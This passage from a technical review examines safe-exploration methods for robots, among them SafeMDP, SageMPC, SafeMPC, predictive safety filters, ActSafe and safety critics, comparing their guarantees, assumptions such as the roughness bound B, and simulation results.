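The comparison measures how much time the robot saves by replanning and by using L, but not how much computation the method saves over a grid, because all three versions plan trajectories. The conditions were also favourable. The researchers drew the constraint functions from a GP, the kind of function the method is designed for. They gave SageMPC-L_q the true Lipschitz constant and set the measurement noise to a standard deviation of only 0.0001.

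They also fixed β at 3, which puts the bounds about 1.7 standard deviations from the mean, instead of using the theorem's wider bounds. Under the GP model, a state whose lower bound is exactly zero then has about a 4 per cent chance of being unsafe, and the robot tends to measure at such states. Even 40 independent runs without a violation would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7 per cent per run, and these runs were not independent, because four runs shared each environment.

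#### The car and its computing time

The second set of simulations used the four-variable car. Unlike the unicycle, the car cannot turn on the spot, so it needs curved paths to reach measuring points and stop safely. It had three tasks:

| Environment | Result |
|---|---|
| Many scattered obstacles | The car reached its goal |
| One large obstacle in front of the goal | The car explored almost the whole area before getting round |
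| A goal that was unsafe to reach | The car settled on the best reachable place without exploring everything |

It violated no constraint in any of them. On a laptop processor, one iteration of the solver took 9.82 milliseconds on average, and the researchers allowed at most 20 iterations per plan. The longest solve took 258.7 milliseconds, in the environment with the large obstacle, where the car had collected 146 measurements. The researchers attribute the time to the growing amount of data. Planning along a path therefore removes the need for a grid, but GP computation still grows with each measurement.

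At 10 metres per second, a real car would travel about 2.6 metres during the longest solve. It would have to plan from the state it expects to be in when the solver finishes, and follow its stored return until then. The reported times cover only planning the trip in step 3 of each round, and the robot also needs time to choose its two goals.

The longest solve took somewhat less time than the estimated 0.4 seconds for one backward search over the car's grid. The two times are not directly comparable, but a fifth variable would lengthen the search to about 40 seconds and hardly enlarge the plan. The planner also needs GP bounds at only 500 points, from 20 iterations of 25 steps, compared with 10,000 positions on the grid.

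All these results come from simulations in which the unknown constraint depended only on the two position coordinates. If a hazard also depended on speed, the robot would need measurements at different speeds, and a faster planner would not reduce the number needed.

### Other planners that keep a way out

Autonomous vehicle navigation has a counterpart to SageMPC's return condition. *Autonomous UAV Navigation in an Unknown Environment via Multi-Trajectory Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes a common rule that a vehicle must always have a trajectory that stops inside the known safe area within the planning horizon. A vehicle that uses this same trajectory to make progress tends to be too cautious, because the known safe area is usually only part of the free space and may grow by the next step.

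The drone in that work therefore plans two trajectories. One heads for the target and may leave the known safe area, while the other stays inside it. As long as both start with the same move, the drone can make that move and then decide again with more information. Prajapat and colleagues agree that such planners keep a vehicle safe, but object that they provide no principled guarantee of exploring the whole area. Such a planner keeps a safe trajectory available, but it may not choose measurements that would enlarge the safe area.

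Some vehicles cannot use a standstill as their return. *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (2025) considers a simulated fixed-wing aircraft, which has to keep flying and must periodically renew a budget, much as a vehicle recharges at a charging station. Its method, ReRoot, grows trees of possible paths backwards from the renewal points into the known safe area. This resembles SafeMDP's return search, but ReRoot keeps only the branches it has grown instead of covering a whole grid. A check called gatekeeper ensures that the aircraft always has a backup trajectory along these branches.

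*A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) computes the safe backup first and then constructs candidate trajectories, whereas SageMPC's solver finds the informative point and the way back together. Separating the two steps makes each problem simpler, but a backup chosen in advance may not suit the most useful measurement.

One benchmark suggests that planning a recovery can keep a system safe with less loss of speed. In *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026), a modelled quadrotor had to fly past an obstacle of uncertain size as quickly as possible. With a standard control barrier function, it collided in all 20 trials because the set the function protected was not safe. It reached the goal every time with both a barrier function that used a backup manoeuvre and the paper's new method, which checks that the quadrotor can recover. The new method took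 22.5 per cent less time on average. However, the obstacle always lay inside a known outer limit, and someone must supply the method's recovery manoeuvre and its error limits beforehand.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind SageMPC, extends the idea to robots whose dynamics are unknown. It requires a planned return that works for every model still consistent with the data, and again lets the robot replan without going back. Its main experiments use models of a racing car and a drone. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, including Prajapat and Krause, 2026) replaces the planned return with a cautious policy obtained beforehand, for example from a simulator, and switches to it when exploration becomes too risky.

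The evidence from physical robots comes instead from a related method, the goal-directed explorer of Shinde and colleagues. Its continuous version has no return requirement, so these experiments cannot show how well a stored return plan works on a real machine.

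## What the exploration guarantees depend on

SafeMDP and SageMPC each have a theorem that limits the number of measurements they need, and the two limits look almost the same. Turchetta and colleagues prove that SafeMDP has found every state it can hope to certify by the time the number of measurements t satisfies

t / (βₜ γₜ) ≥ C |R| / ε²

Prajapat and colleagues prove that SageMPC stops after at most n measurements, where n is the largest number that satisfies

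n / (βₙ γₙ) ≤ C / ε²

In both formulas, β sets the width of the confidence bounds, γ is the information capacity and ε is the tolerance. C equals 8/ln(1 + 1/ρ²), where ρ is the measurement noise. The formulas visibly differ only in |R|, the number of states SafeMDP could safely reach with perfect measurements.

Suppose a rover can safely reach 5,000 square metres of ground, and ρ and ε are both 0.1. C is then about 1.73, which gives these thresholds:

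| Grid spacing | Safely reachable cells | SafeMDP's threshold | SageMPC's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 5,000 | 867,000 | 173 |
| 0.5 m | 20,000 | 3.5 million | 173 |
| 0.25 m | 80,000 | 13.9 million | 173 |

SafeMDP's threshold quadruples each time the spacing halves, even though the ground and its hazards stay the same. The limit on the number of measurements is a separate quantity, and it rises more than fourfold because β and γ also increase as measurements accumulate. SafeMDP's theorem also uses a much larger β, so the table understates the difference between the two limits.

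SageMPC's limit of n measurements also limits the total time. In each round, the robot needs at most T_c seconds to drive to the start of its planned trip and T seconds for the trip itself, so exploration takes at most n(T + T_c) seconds. SafeMDP's theorem limits the number of measurements but doesn't include the moves between them.

### Why the number of states drops out

The factor |R| appears because Turchetta and colleagues restart the count of measurements whenever the visitable set grows. A limited number of measurements is enough to make an incomplete set grow, but the set may grow by only one state, so they allow that many measurements for each of the |R| states.

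Prajapat and colleagues use a single count for the whole run. Their robot measures only where the gap w is at least ε. The gap is at most 2√β σ, where σ is the GP's standard deviation at that state, and they show that

w² ≤ 4βσ² ≤ Cβ × ½ ln(1 + σ²/ρ²)

The factor ½ ln(1 + σ²/ρ²) is the information the measurement provides about q. Over n measurements, the squared gaps add up to at least nε², and the information adds up to at most γₙ, by the definition of information capacity. Therefore nε² ≤ Cβₙγₙ, which is the limit in the theorem.

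For example, let √β = 2, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. A gap of at least 0.2 means that σ is at least 0.05, so each measurement provides at least ½ ln(1.25), or about 0.11 units of information. If there were only 20 units to collect, the robot could make at most 179 such measurements. This example holds β and γ fixed, but both rise with n, so the argument works only if their product grows more slowly than n, as Prajapat and colleagues assume.

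A measurement uses up information whether or not it enlarges the safe set, so the count of measurements no longer depends on the number of enlargements. The same count seems to apply to SafeMDP, although neither paper says so, because SafeMDP also measures only at gaps above ε, except possibly in its last measurement. It would sometimes have to repeat its set calculations without measuring, since its visitable set grows by only one move per round. If this is right, |R| comes from the way the 2016 proof counts measurements, and a finer grid would slow SafeMDP's computation without requiring many more measurements.

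The theorems also guarantee exploration of different areas. SafeMDP's covers what can be certified with the Lipschitz rule, whereas SageMPC's covers the round trips of at most T seconds along which q is always at least ε. In the long corridor where q is 0.2 everywhere, SafeMDP with one-metre cells could not get far, but SageMPC's theorem with ε = 0.1 covers as much of the corridor as a round trip of T seconds can reach.

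### Dimension and the information capacity

The number of variables does not appear in C/ε², but it affects γₙ. Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, establish how fast γₙ grows for two common kernels when the unknown function has d inputs. For the squared exponential kernel, which describes very smooth functions, it grows as

(ln n)^(d+1) / (ln ln n)^d

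For the Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions, it grows as

n^(d/(2ν+d))

where a larger ν means a smoother function. Both rates are exact up to constant factors. The table compares them, using ν = 5/2 for the Matérn kernel as in the Mars simulation.

| Inputs d | Growth of γₙ from n = 1,000 to 1,000,000, squared exponential | The same, Matérn | Growth of SageMPC's limit when ε halves, Matérn |
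|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 7.2 times | 25 times |
| 3 | 6.4 times | 13 times | 256 times |
| 4 | 9.4 times | 22 times | 260,000 times |
| 5 | 14 times | 32 times | No limit once ε is small |

The last column follows from the formula for β, which grows in proportion to γ for large n. The product βₙγₙ then grows as n^(2d/(2ν+d)), which is slower than n only if d is less than 2ν. Prajapat and colleagues call their assumption about this product "not restrictive", provided the kernel is smooth enough. With ν = 5/2, however, the assumption fails when the constraint has five or more inputs. With the squared exponential kernel it always holds, and halving ε multiplies the limit by four, up to logarithmic factors.

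These figures are an upper limit, and a real robot may need far fewer measurements. But confidence bounds cannot in general avoid the dependence of β on γ when each measurement location depends on earlier readings, according to a 2023 result by Lattimore that Janz and colleagues cite.

Even for two inputs, the guarantee for the Matérn kernel was not fully proved when Prajapat and colleagues wrote their paper. They cite growth rates for γₙ from 2010 and 2021. *A General $\widetilde{\Omega}(\sqrt{T \gamma_T})$ Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits* (2026) gives the 2010 exponent as d(d+1)/(2ν + d(d+1)), which is 6/11 here. With that exponent, βₙγₙ could grow as n^(12/11), which is too fast for the theorem. The 2021 rate was slow enough, but it depended on an assumption that nobody had verified for either kernel, as far as Janz and colleagues knew. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper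 Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) proved nearly the same rate without that assumption, and Janz and colleagues then removed the remaining logarithmic gap. The product now provably grows as n^(4/7).

The 2025 paper also shows how the limit depends on the size of the area. For the Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, doubling the area's radius raises the upper bound on γₙ by a factor of about 2.7 with two inputs and 5.7 with five. SageMPC's theorem therefore depends on the size of the area to be explored, though not on the grid.

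No algorithm can avoid the effect of dimension in kernel bandits, a related problem where the goal is to find the maximum of an unknown function, usually with no safety constraint. *A General Lower Bound* reports a 2017 result for the Matérn kernel with smoothness ν: over n measurements of a function with d inputs, the total loss from measuring at inferior points grows at least as fast as n^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)). At that rate, with ν = 5/2, halving the average loss takes about 7 times as many measurements with two inputs and 16 times as many with five. *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) similarly notes that these algorithms can perform very badly when the dimension is high and the function is rough. Learning a constraint over a whole area is unlikely to be easier, since the robot also has to stay safe while it measures.

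In these formulas, d is the number of variables that affect the unknown constraint, which may be smaller than the number of state variables. For the simulated unicycle, d is 2 because the obstacles depend only on position, so the first row of the table applies. If the hazard also depended on speed, d would be 3. The planner has to handle all five state variables in either case, but the dynamics are given, so it needs no measurements to learn them. SageMPC's small number of measurements is therefore plausible for obstacles on a map, but much less so for an aircraft whose unknown limits depend on speed, angle and turning rate together.

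### What safety and completeness each require

Prajapat and colleagues need fewer assumptions to prove safety than to prove completeness. The table shows what can go wrong when a condition fails, assuming the planner still rejects any trip without a certified return.

| Condition | Effect on safety if it fails | Effect on completeness if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| B is high enough for the true q | The robot may enter unsafe states | The robot may wrongly rule out safe ground |
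| The robot can stay in the safe set forever | It may become unsafe after returning | Exploration may end early |
| The robot can drive safely between any two points of the safe set | None, if it stays where it is | It may be unable to start the next trip |
| βₙγₙ grows more slowly than n | None | Exploration may not finish within any known time |
| Useful round trips take at most T seconds | None | Safe ground further away may remain unexplored |
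| The robot can approach the edge of certified ground and return | None | It may stop although more ground is safe |

The time limit T is easy to overlook because exploration counts as complete under the theorem for any T. In the unicycle simulations, T was one second, so the theorem covered only places the robot could visit and return from within one second. But if the safe set grows during exploration, the robot can start later trips from further out.

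The completeness proof also excludes some unusual shapes, such as two safe areas that touch only at a single point.

### A pendulum that cannot turn back

Prajapat and colleagues explain the last condition with a pendulum that can rotate only anticlockwise. It starts at a safe position, with an unknown unsafe region ahead. To learn about that region, it has to approach the edge of the arc certified as safe. If it detects an obstacle there, it can no longer avoid a collision.

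Suppose the pendulum starts at 0 degrees and must return there, and only the arc up to 90 degrees is certified safe. The only way back is to complete the circle, which means passing through uncertified angles. SageMPC would find no certified round trip, so the pendulum would stay where it is. This is the right decision if there is an obstacle at 120 degrees. But if the whole circle is safe, complete exploration should include the full turn, and there is no safe way to learn that the circle is safe.

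The completeness proof relies on measurements where the lower bound reaches zero. A car that can stop and reverse can normally take these measurements. The pendulum's returnable set ends at 0 degrees, but the lower bound reaches zero at 90 degrees. The pendulum never takes a measurement there, so the gap at 90 degrees can remain large after exploration ends.

Prajapat and colleagues show that a system meets the condition if it can make small changes of state in any direction. They say many cars, wheeled robots and drones can do this. Their proof assumes that the controls are unlimited. For limited controls, they suggest treating the control as part of the state, but they do not work through an example.

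The limit matters when a vehicle is moving fast. A car that needs 25 metres to stop has to turn back or brake well inside the certified ground, but it can still measure at the edge by approaching slowly. A fixed-wing aircraft in a corridor too narrow to turn round in cannot do this, and by the same reasoning it is in the same position as the pendulum.

### Choosing the limit on roughness

Safety depends most directly on B, the assumed limit on how rough q is relative to the kernel. B limits the norm of q, a single number that depends on the function's shape everywhere. Suppose q is zero apart from a dip around each rock, where each dip has the same shape as the kernel and is 0.5 deep at its centre, and the rocks are far apart. One rock gives a norm of 0.5, while a hundred rocks give 0.5 × √100 = 5. An engineer who knows the size of the rocks but not their number therefore cannot calculate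 B.

Guessing B too low can be dangerous. Suppose the threshold is zero, the GP predicts q = 0.35 at a state with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the noise term adds 1 to √β. With B = 2, the lower bound is 0.35 − 0.3 = 0.05, so the robot may enter. If the right value is B = 5, the lower bound is 0.35 − 0.6 = −0.25, and the robot should stay out. Guessing too high avoids this risk but may prevent exploration. *PACSBO* (2024) describes the same tradeoff.

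*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) examines the problem for SafeOpt, the method that SafeMDP extends to moving systems. SafeOpt searches for the best setting of, for example, a robot controller, while trying only settings it has certified as safe. The paper considers the need for B a central obstacle to using such methods in practice. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), says that, as far as its authors know, nobody can currently derive B from typical engineering knowledge. It also reports that invalid values of B led to significant safety violations in numerical experiments. SafeMDP and SageMPC use the same kind of assumption, so the objection applies to them too.

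Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO, which uses only a Lipschitz constant and a bound on the noise to decide what is safe. For example, if a reading is 1.0 and the noise is at most 0.2, the true value there is at least 0.8, so with L = 0.25 per metre the function is at least zero everywhere within 3.2 metres. The GP only helps to choose where to measure, so a wrong B no longer makes the system unsafe. They report that LoSBO performed better than existing methods on several classes of functions.

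But the Lipschitz constant L is usually unknown too. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that estimating it is about as difficult as estimating the norm. For a rover, L at least has a physical meaning, because it limits how quickly the ground can become dangerous. But a cliff edge may require an L so large that the rover can certify almost nothing as safe.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* instead estimates the norm from data, deliberately on the high side, and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. Data can show that B is too low, but they cannot by themselves show that it is high enough, since there may be more rocks where nobody has measured. Any such method must therefore assume that the measured part of the function is informative about the rest.

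### From the theorems to the programs

The theorems would not have covered the published simulations even if B had been known, because the researchers set β by hand, at 2 for SafeMDP and 3 for SageMPC. Fiedler and colleagues write that, as far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used such shortcuts and so lost its guarantee. One reason for the shortcuts is that the theoretical bounds can be so wide that exploration never starts.

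The recommended bound is narrower than the usual one and still valid. The usual formula contains γₙ, the most information that measurements at any n locations could give. A robot's measurements often lie close together along a route, so they give less. The recommended formula uses the information from the locations where the system actually measured. In earlier experiments, bounds of this type were often not much wider than hand-set ones. SafeMDP and SageMPC could apparently use them too, but would still need a valid B.

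SageMPC's solver can also miss a plan that exists, and the effect on completeness depends on which of its searches fails:

- If the solver misses the best optimistic goal, exploration may stop too early. Suppose the robot might be able to get within 5 metres of its destination, but the solver finds only a place 20 metres away. If the robot already has a certified place 18 metres away, it goes there and finishes.
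- If the solver misses the best pessimistic goal, the robot may continue exploring when it could already have finished.
- If the solver misses an informative trip, the robot returns to the safe set unnecessarily. If the search fails again there, the robot has no next measurement to make.

These consequences follow from the algorithm, but the paper does not discuss them. None of them makes the exploration unsafe. Trying several initial routes before stopping would make an early stop less likely, but failing on all of them would not prove that no plan exists.

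Checking the constraint only at separate times threatens safety itself, because the car could violate the constraint between checks. On the straight track, the checks are up to about 1.5 metres apart, so every point on the car's path is within about 0.75 metres of a checked one. If L = 0.25 per metre, requiring a lower bound of about 0.19 at each check, instead of zero, would cover the whole path. The car could not then use ground where q is between zero and 0.19, though more time steps would allow a smaller margin.

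## Judging returnability when continuous dynamics must be learned

SageMPC is given the robot's dynamics, so it can simulate a return trip exactly. When the robot has to learn its dynamics, where a planned sequence of controls leads depends on which model is right. A rover whose model underestimates how far it slides on gravel could apply every planned control correctly and still end up in a ditch. The planner therefore needs one plan that brings the robot back under every model the data still allow. The rover on the ledge likewise needed a single return policy for its whole belief.

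Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, plan such returns with an algorithm called SafeMPC. They write the dynamics as

next state = h(x, u) + g(x, u)

where x is the state and u is the control. The function h is a rough model that the engineer supplies, such as textbook physics with an approximate mass. The function g is the error of that model, and a GP learns it from observed transitions. The limits on states and controls are known, so the robot only has to learn how it moves.

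### Following a region through the plan

If the robot knows its current state exactly, the GP gives a range for the next one. For every later step, the planner starts from a whole region of possible states and has to find where any of them could lead. SafeMPC represents these regions as ellipsoids, which are easy to compare with straight-edged constraints. For each step of the plan, it does the following:

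1. Move and stretch the current ellipsoid as a linear approximation of h would.
2. Add the GP's confidence range for g at the centre of the ellipsoid.
3. Add a margin for the error of the linear approximation and for changes in g away from the centre. Lipschitz constants limit both.
4. Enclose the result in a new ellipsoid.

With one state variable and a linear h, the half-width r of the region changes by a simple rule:

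new r = |a| r + βσ + L_g r

Here a is the factor by which h stretches distances, βσ is the GP's confidence range, and L_g limits how fast g can change. Suppose a robot moves along a line and h gives its new position as its old position plus the control, so a = 1. With L_g = 0.2 and βσ = 0.05 metres, the half-width grows from 0.05 metres after one step to 0.37 metres after five.

This growth is partly artificial, because the robot will observe its position as it moves and can correct its course. SafeMPC therefore plans with feedback, which adds a correction proportional to the distance from the ellipsoid's centre. If the correction removes half of each deviation, a falls to 0.5. The margin for g rises from 0.2r to about 0.22r, because the control now varies with the state.

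| Half-width of the region (metres) after | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Feedback | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Feedback, GP range twice as wide | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The example keeps the GP's range constant. In a real plan the range widens as the robot moves away from its data, so the regions grow faster. The regions also include some outcomes that no single model would produce, because the calculation allows any error within the bounds at each step, including different errors on two visits to the same state.

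### Where the plan has to end

SafeMPC accepts a plan only if every region satisfies the constraints and the last one fits inside a known safe region. The engineer must also supply a controller that keeps the system in the safe region. Together, these conditions extend the safety guarantee from the plan's few steps to all later time.

Suppose the safe region extends 0.2 metres to either side of the robot's base. Without feedback, a plan can have at most three steps, because the fourth region is too wide to fit. With feedback, the half-width never exceeds about 0.18 metres, so the plan can have any number of steps. If the GP's range is twice as wide, even a plan with feedback can have only two steps. Measurements that narrow the range therefore let the robot make longer trips.

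SafeMPC replans after every control and, like SageMPC, falls back on its stored plan if it finds no new one. Koller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system satisfies its constraints at every time step. The theorem also guarantees return, because a valid plan into the safe region always exists. It does not establish how much of the state space the robot will explore. SafeMPC's safe region stays fixed, whereas SageMPC's can grow. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that the safe region and controller SafeMPC requires are difficult to find for general systems.

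SafeMPC was tested on a simulated pendulum that a weak motor had to keep upright. The rough model had too low a mass and no friction. In one experiment, the program could start the pendulum in any state before each of 300 measurements. With a one-step horizon, it could measure only states one step outside the safe region, and it soon learned little more. A four-step horizon gave the most information. With five steps, the predicted final region was at first too large to fit inside the safe region, so the early measurements were overly cautious.

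A second experiment ran for 200 steps without resets, and a four-step horizon was again the best. At every horizon except one step, the planner learned more when it also planned a separate trajectory for gathering information that had to share only its first control with the return plan.

Koller and colleagues set the confidence range to two standard deviations instead of the wider theoretical value, so the theorem does not strictly cover their experiments. The pendulum also has only two state variables.

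### Correcting a learner's proposed action

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, use planned returns to supervise another algorithm. At each time step, a learner proposes an action u_L without having to consider safety. A predictive safety filter then searches for a backup plan v₀, v₁, … that satisfies the constraints, ends in a safe terminal set and minimises

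‖u_L − v₀‖

If a valid plan can start with the proposed action, the predictive filter leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the closest action that can start a valid plan. A learner driving towards a wall can therefore keep accelerating as long as the car could still brake in time afterwards. The filter requires only a plan from the current state, not a barrier function.

It handles uncertainty differently from SafeMPC. It plans a single path with the average model and keeps that path further from the constraints at each step. If a constraint limits some quantity to 1, then i steps ahead the plan must keep it below 1 − εᵢ, where

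εᵢ = ε (1 − ρ^(i/2)) / (1 − ρ^(1/2))

The designer chooses ε, and ρ describes how slowly feedback can correct a deviation. Wabersich and Zeilinger used ρ = 0.99, ε = 0.02 and 20-step plans in their experiment. By this formula, the margin is 2 per cent of the limit after one step and 38 per cent after 20. It would leave no allowed range from 58 steps onwards, so long plans are a problem here too. The filter also rejects plans that pass through states where the model is too uncertain, so the learner can enter unfamiliar areas only gradually.

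By the theorem, for every ε the filter can tolerate model errors below some size. If the errors stay below that size with the required probability and a plan exists at the start, the system satisfies its constraints at all times with the same probability. The theorem does not give this size. The paper suggests finding it by simulation, lowering the permitted error until every sampled run succeeds.

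In the experiment, a learner had to swing a pendulum from hanging to upright (180 degrees) without passing 185 degrees. It had little data except near the hanging position. The terminal set contained only slow movements within 30 degrees of hanging, so before each action the filter needed a plan for getting the pendulum back down. The learner succeeded after eight episodes, or about 30 seconds, without a violation. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learner violated the limits.

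In general, the filter guarantees that the system will keep satisfying its constraints. Whether it also guarantees return depends on the terminal set. In this experiment, the set lay around the starting position, so the pendulum could always get back. But Wabersich and Zeilinger also suggest using regions around stable resting states, and a filter with that kind of terminal set would let a rover park on the crater floor.

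The guarantee also depends heavily on the model. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that minor deviations from the assumed model can make the filter fail. They add a second planning problem that penalises constraint violations instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution. Following its solutions leads the system back towards states where the original filter works. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) extends the approach to neural network dynamics models.

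### Limiting the expected cost of a policy

A filter blocks dangerous actions but does not select informative ones, so exploration through a filter can be arbitrarily bad, as *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) points out. ActSafe instead chooses a complete policy for each episode, which has a fixed length of T steps. Unsafe events have a cost, such as 1 for each collision. A policy π counts as safe if its expected total cost J_c over an episode is at most a budget d.

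The true dynamics are unknown, so ActSafe requires the policy to stay within the budget under the worst plausible model f:

max over plausible f of J_c(π, f) ≤ d

Suppose the budget is 25. ActSafe allows a policy if three plausible models predict expected costs of 4, 9 and 22, but rules it out if one of them predicts 30, however low the other predictions are. Among the allowed policies, it chooses one that should visit states where the model's predictions are most uncertain. After a set number of episodes, it switches to collecting reward.

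As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the algorithm runs has an expected cost within the budget. The proof assumes an initial set of safe policies and confidence bounds that contain the true dynamics. The guarantee is weaker than SafeMPC's because it limits only the average cost. For example, a policy with a 10 per cent chance of a cost of 250, and no cost otherwise, would meet a budget of 25. The theorem also does not cover returnability, because each episode begins with a reset.

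ActSafe does have something that SafeMPC and the predictive filter lack, which is a limit on how long learning takes. After enough episodes, it finds a policy whose reward is within ε of the best among those it can reach by a given number of expansions of the safe set. The required number of episodes n must satisfy

n / (γₙ βₙ⁴) ≥ a constant × T⁶ / ε²

Doubling the length of an episode therefore multiplies the threshold by 64. A limit exists only if γₙβₙ⁴ grows more slowly than n. If βₙ grows roughly as √γₙ, as it does in Koller and colleagues' formula, then γₙβₙ⁴ grows roughly as γₙ³. For the Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, this is slow enough with two inputs but not with three. Even a pendulum has three inputs, because its next state depends on its angle, its speed and the motor's torque. With the squared exponential kernel, the limit exists for any number of inputs.

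#### The theory and the two sets of experiments

None of the experiments uses the guaranteed algorithm exactly. The GP experiments come closer than those with camera images, which replace the GP with neural networks.

| | GP experiments | Camera-image experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the dynamics | GP | Ensemble of neural networks |
| Worst plausible cost | Highest cost among several sampled trajectories | Predicted cost plus a penalty where the networks disagree |
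| How the program enforces the budget | Large penalty for exceeding it | Optimiser that keeps away from the limit |
| Safety during initial data collection | Counts from the first episode | Ignored for the first 200,000 steps |

The GP experiments used a pendulum and a cart with a pole on it. ActSafe explored for ten episodes and incurred no cost in either task. A version that treated the average model as correct and an explorer with no safety constraint both incurred costs. The pendulum had a cost budget of zero, which rules out any violation because costs cannot be negative. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward than either alternative achieved.

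To test ActSafe on camera images, As and colleagues used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, with a constraint budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode. The policy had 750,000 parameters, far more than in earlier work on provably safe exploration. ActSafe violated the constraint much less than the methods it was compared with, though one of them, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward.

These results show a lower measured risk, but the safety theorem does not apply because it requires the true dynamics to lie within the plausible set, which here contains only the networks in the ensemble. If all the networks make the same mistake, they agree and the penalty stays small. The size of the penalty was also tuned by hand.

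The first 200,000 steps make up 4 per cent of the training run, but a robot that can be wrecked needs protection while collecting them. As and colleagues suggest collecting them under supervision or in a simulator. They tested the simulator option by training for 300,000 steps in one simulation and then changing the motor gearing and the floor's damping. Without the pessimistic constraint and the cautious optimiser, the method sometimes exceeded its budget after the change.

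### Learning when to turn back

ActSafe relies on someone to reset the system after each episode. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) instead trains two policies, a forward policy that attempts the task and a reset policy that brings the robot back to the start. The program also learns a value function from experience, which estimates how well the reset policy would do from each state. If the forward policy is about to enter a state whose value is too low, the program aborts the attempt and switches to the reset policy.

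This learned estimate of returnability serves the same purpose as SafeMDP's return operator, but it doesn't need a list of states or a model of the dynamics. Eysenbach and colleagues report fewer manual resets and fewer actions that led to irreversible states. The robot still took some of these actions, so the method lowers the estimated risk of getting stuck but does not guarantee return.

*Recovery RL* (2020) uses a similar division to avoid constraint violations. Before the task begins, the program learns from existing data where violations are likely. One policy then pursues the task, and a recovery policy takes over when a violation seems likely. The method's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of earlier methods in six simulated domains, and about three times theirs on a physical robot. The cautious fallback policy of Wendl and colleagues is a more recent version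 of this idea.

#### What the critic learns to predict

A function that predicts future failure from a state and an action is often called a safety critic. The program can train it on single moves, without waiting to see how each attempt ends, because the target for one state uses the critic's own prediction for the next. Yang and colleagues use a version for deterministic systems:

G(x, u) = 1 if state x violates the constraint

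G(x, u) = γ × the lowest G(x′, u′) over the next actions u′, otherwise

Here x′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the information capacity). If the system can stay safe forever after the action, G is zero. If a violation is unavoidable and at best N steps away, G is γᴺ. A critic that evaluates a particular policy uses that policy's next action instead of the best one. With random transitions, the target is an average over the possible next states.

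Suppose a slippery slope leads into a pit and γ = 0.9. G is 1 in the pit. The only possible move on the slope leads into the pit, so G is 0.9 there. Moving from the flat ground onto the slope has G = 0.81, while moving away from the slope has G = 0. The rover can therefore use the critic to detect the danger before it reaches the slope, even though the slope itself does no damage.

Discounting makes distant failures look harmless. A crash that is certain to happen in 20 steps has a value of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. If the recovery policy takes over only when G exceeds 0.3, it will not react until 11 steps before the crash, when it is already too late. With exact values, treating any state with a value above zero as unsafe avoids this problem, but a neural network rarely outputs exactly zero, even for safe states.

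#### How a missing observation spreads

Suppose an operator stopped the rover just as it drove onto the slope, so the data include nothing after that move. The critic's value for the slope must then be extrapolated from other states, and it might be 0.05 if the slope resembles safe ground elsewhere. The training target for the move onto the slope is then 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, but the correct value is 0.81. Repeating the training on the same move only fits the critic more closely to the wrong target.

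A safety guarantee requires a limit on the error at each state an explorer might enter. As with the networks that approximate W, a critic's low average error does not provide this limit. GP methods get it by assuming a bound on how rough the unknown function can be. Training a critic only on examples involves no such assumption, so its output is only an estimate of risk.

Recorded failures can fill some of the gaps. But Yang and colleagues point out that the results of *Recovery RL* depend on how well the earlier data cover the state space, and data are often scarce where safety matters most. For example, there are no records of rovers getting stuck in a crater that no rover has visited.

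### When the model and the safe zone limit each other

Yang and colleagues ask how far safe exploration can go when the dynamics are unknown. A better model can enlarge the feasible zone, and the larger zone provides data that improve the model. Their algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), alternates between enlarging the zone and improving the model.

The model gives a set of possible next states for every combination of state and action. SEE starts from a model whose sets all contain the true result, then repeats these steps:

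1. Compute the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Try every state-action pair in the zone and record where it leads.
3. For the remaining pairs, delete possible results that contradict the recorded ones or each other under the Lipschitz assumption.

In step 1, SEE calculates G as above but uses the worst possible next state in place of the known one. The pairs with G = 0 form the zone. On a finite grid, repeating the calculation converges to the correct answer.

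For step 3, suppose a recorded action led to position 0, and an untried pair at distance 1 might lead to any whole-number position from −3 to 3. If L = 2, the untried pair's result must be within 2 of position 0, so SEE deletes −3 and 3. Finding every result that SEE could delete is NP-hard, so the practical version deletes a result only if some other pair has no possible result close enough to it. This may leave impossible results in the model, which can make the zone smaller but not unsafe.

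Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and the model's uncertainty never grows. On a finite grid, both stop changing after a finite number of rounds. They call this an equilibrium, in which the zone is the largest the model allows and the model is the best that can be learned from data in the zone.

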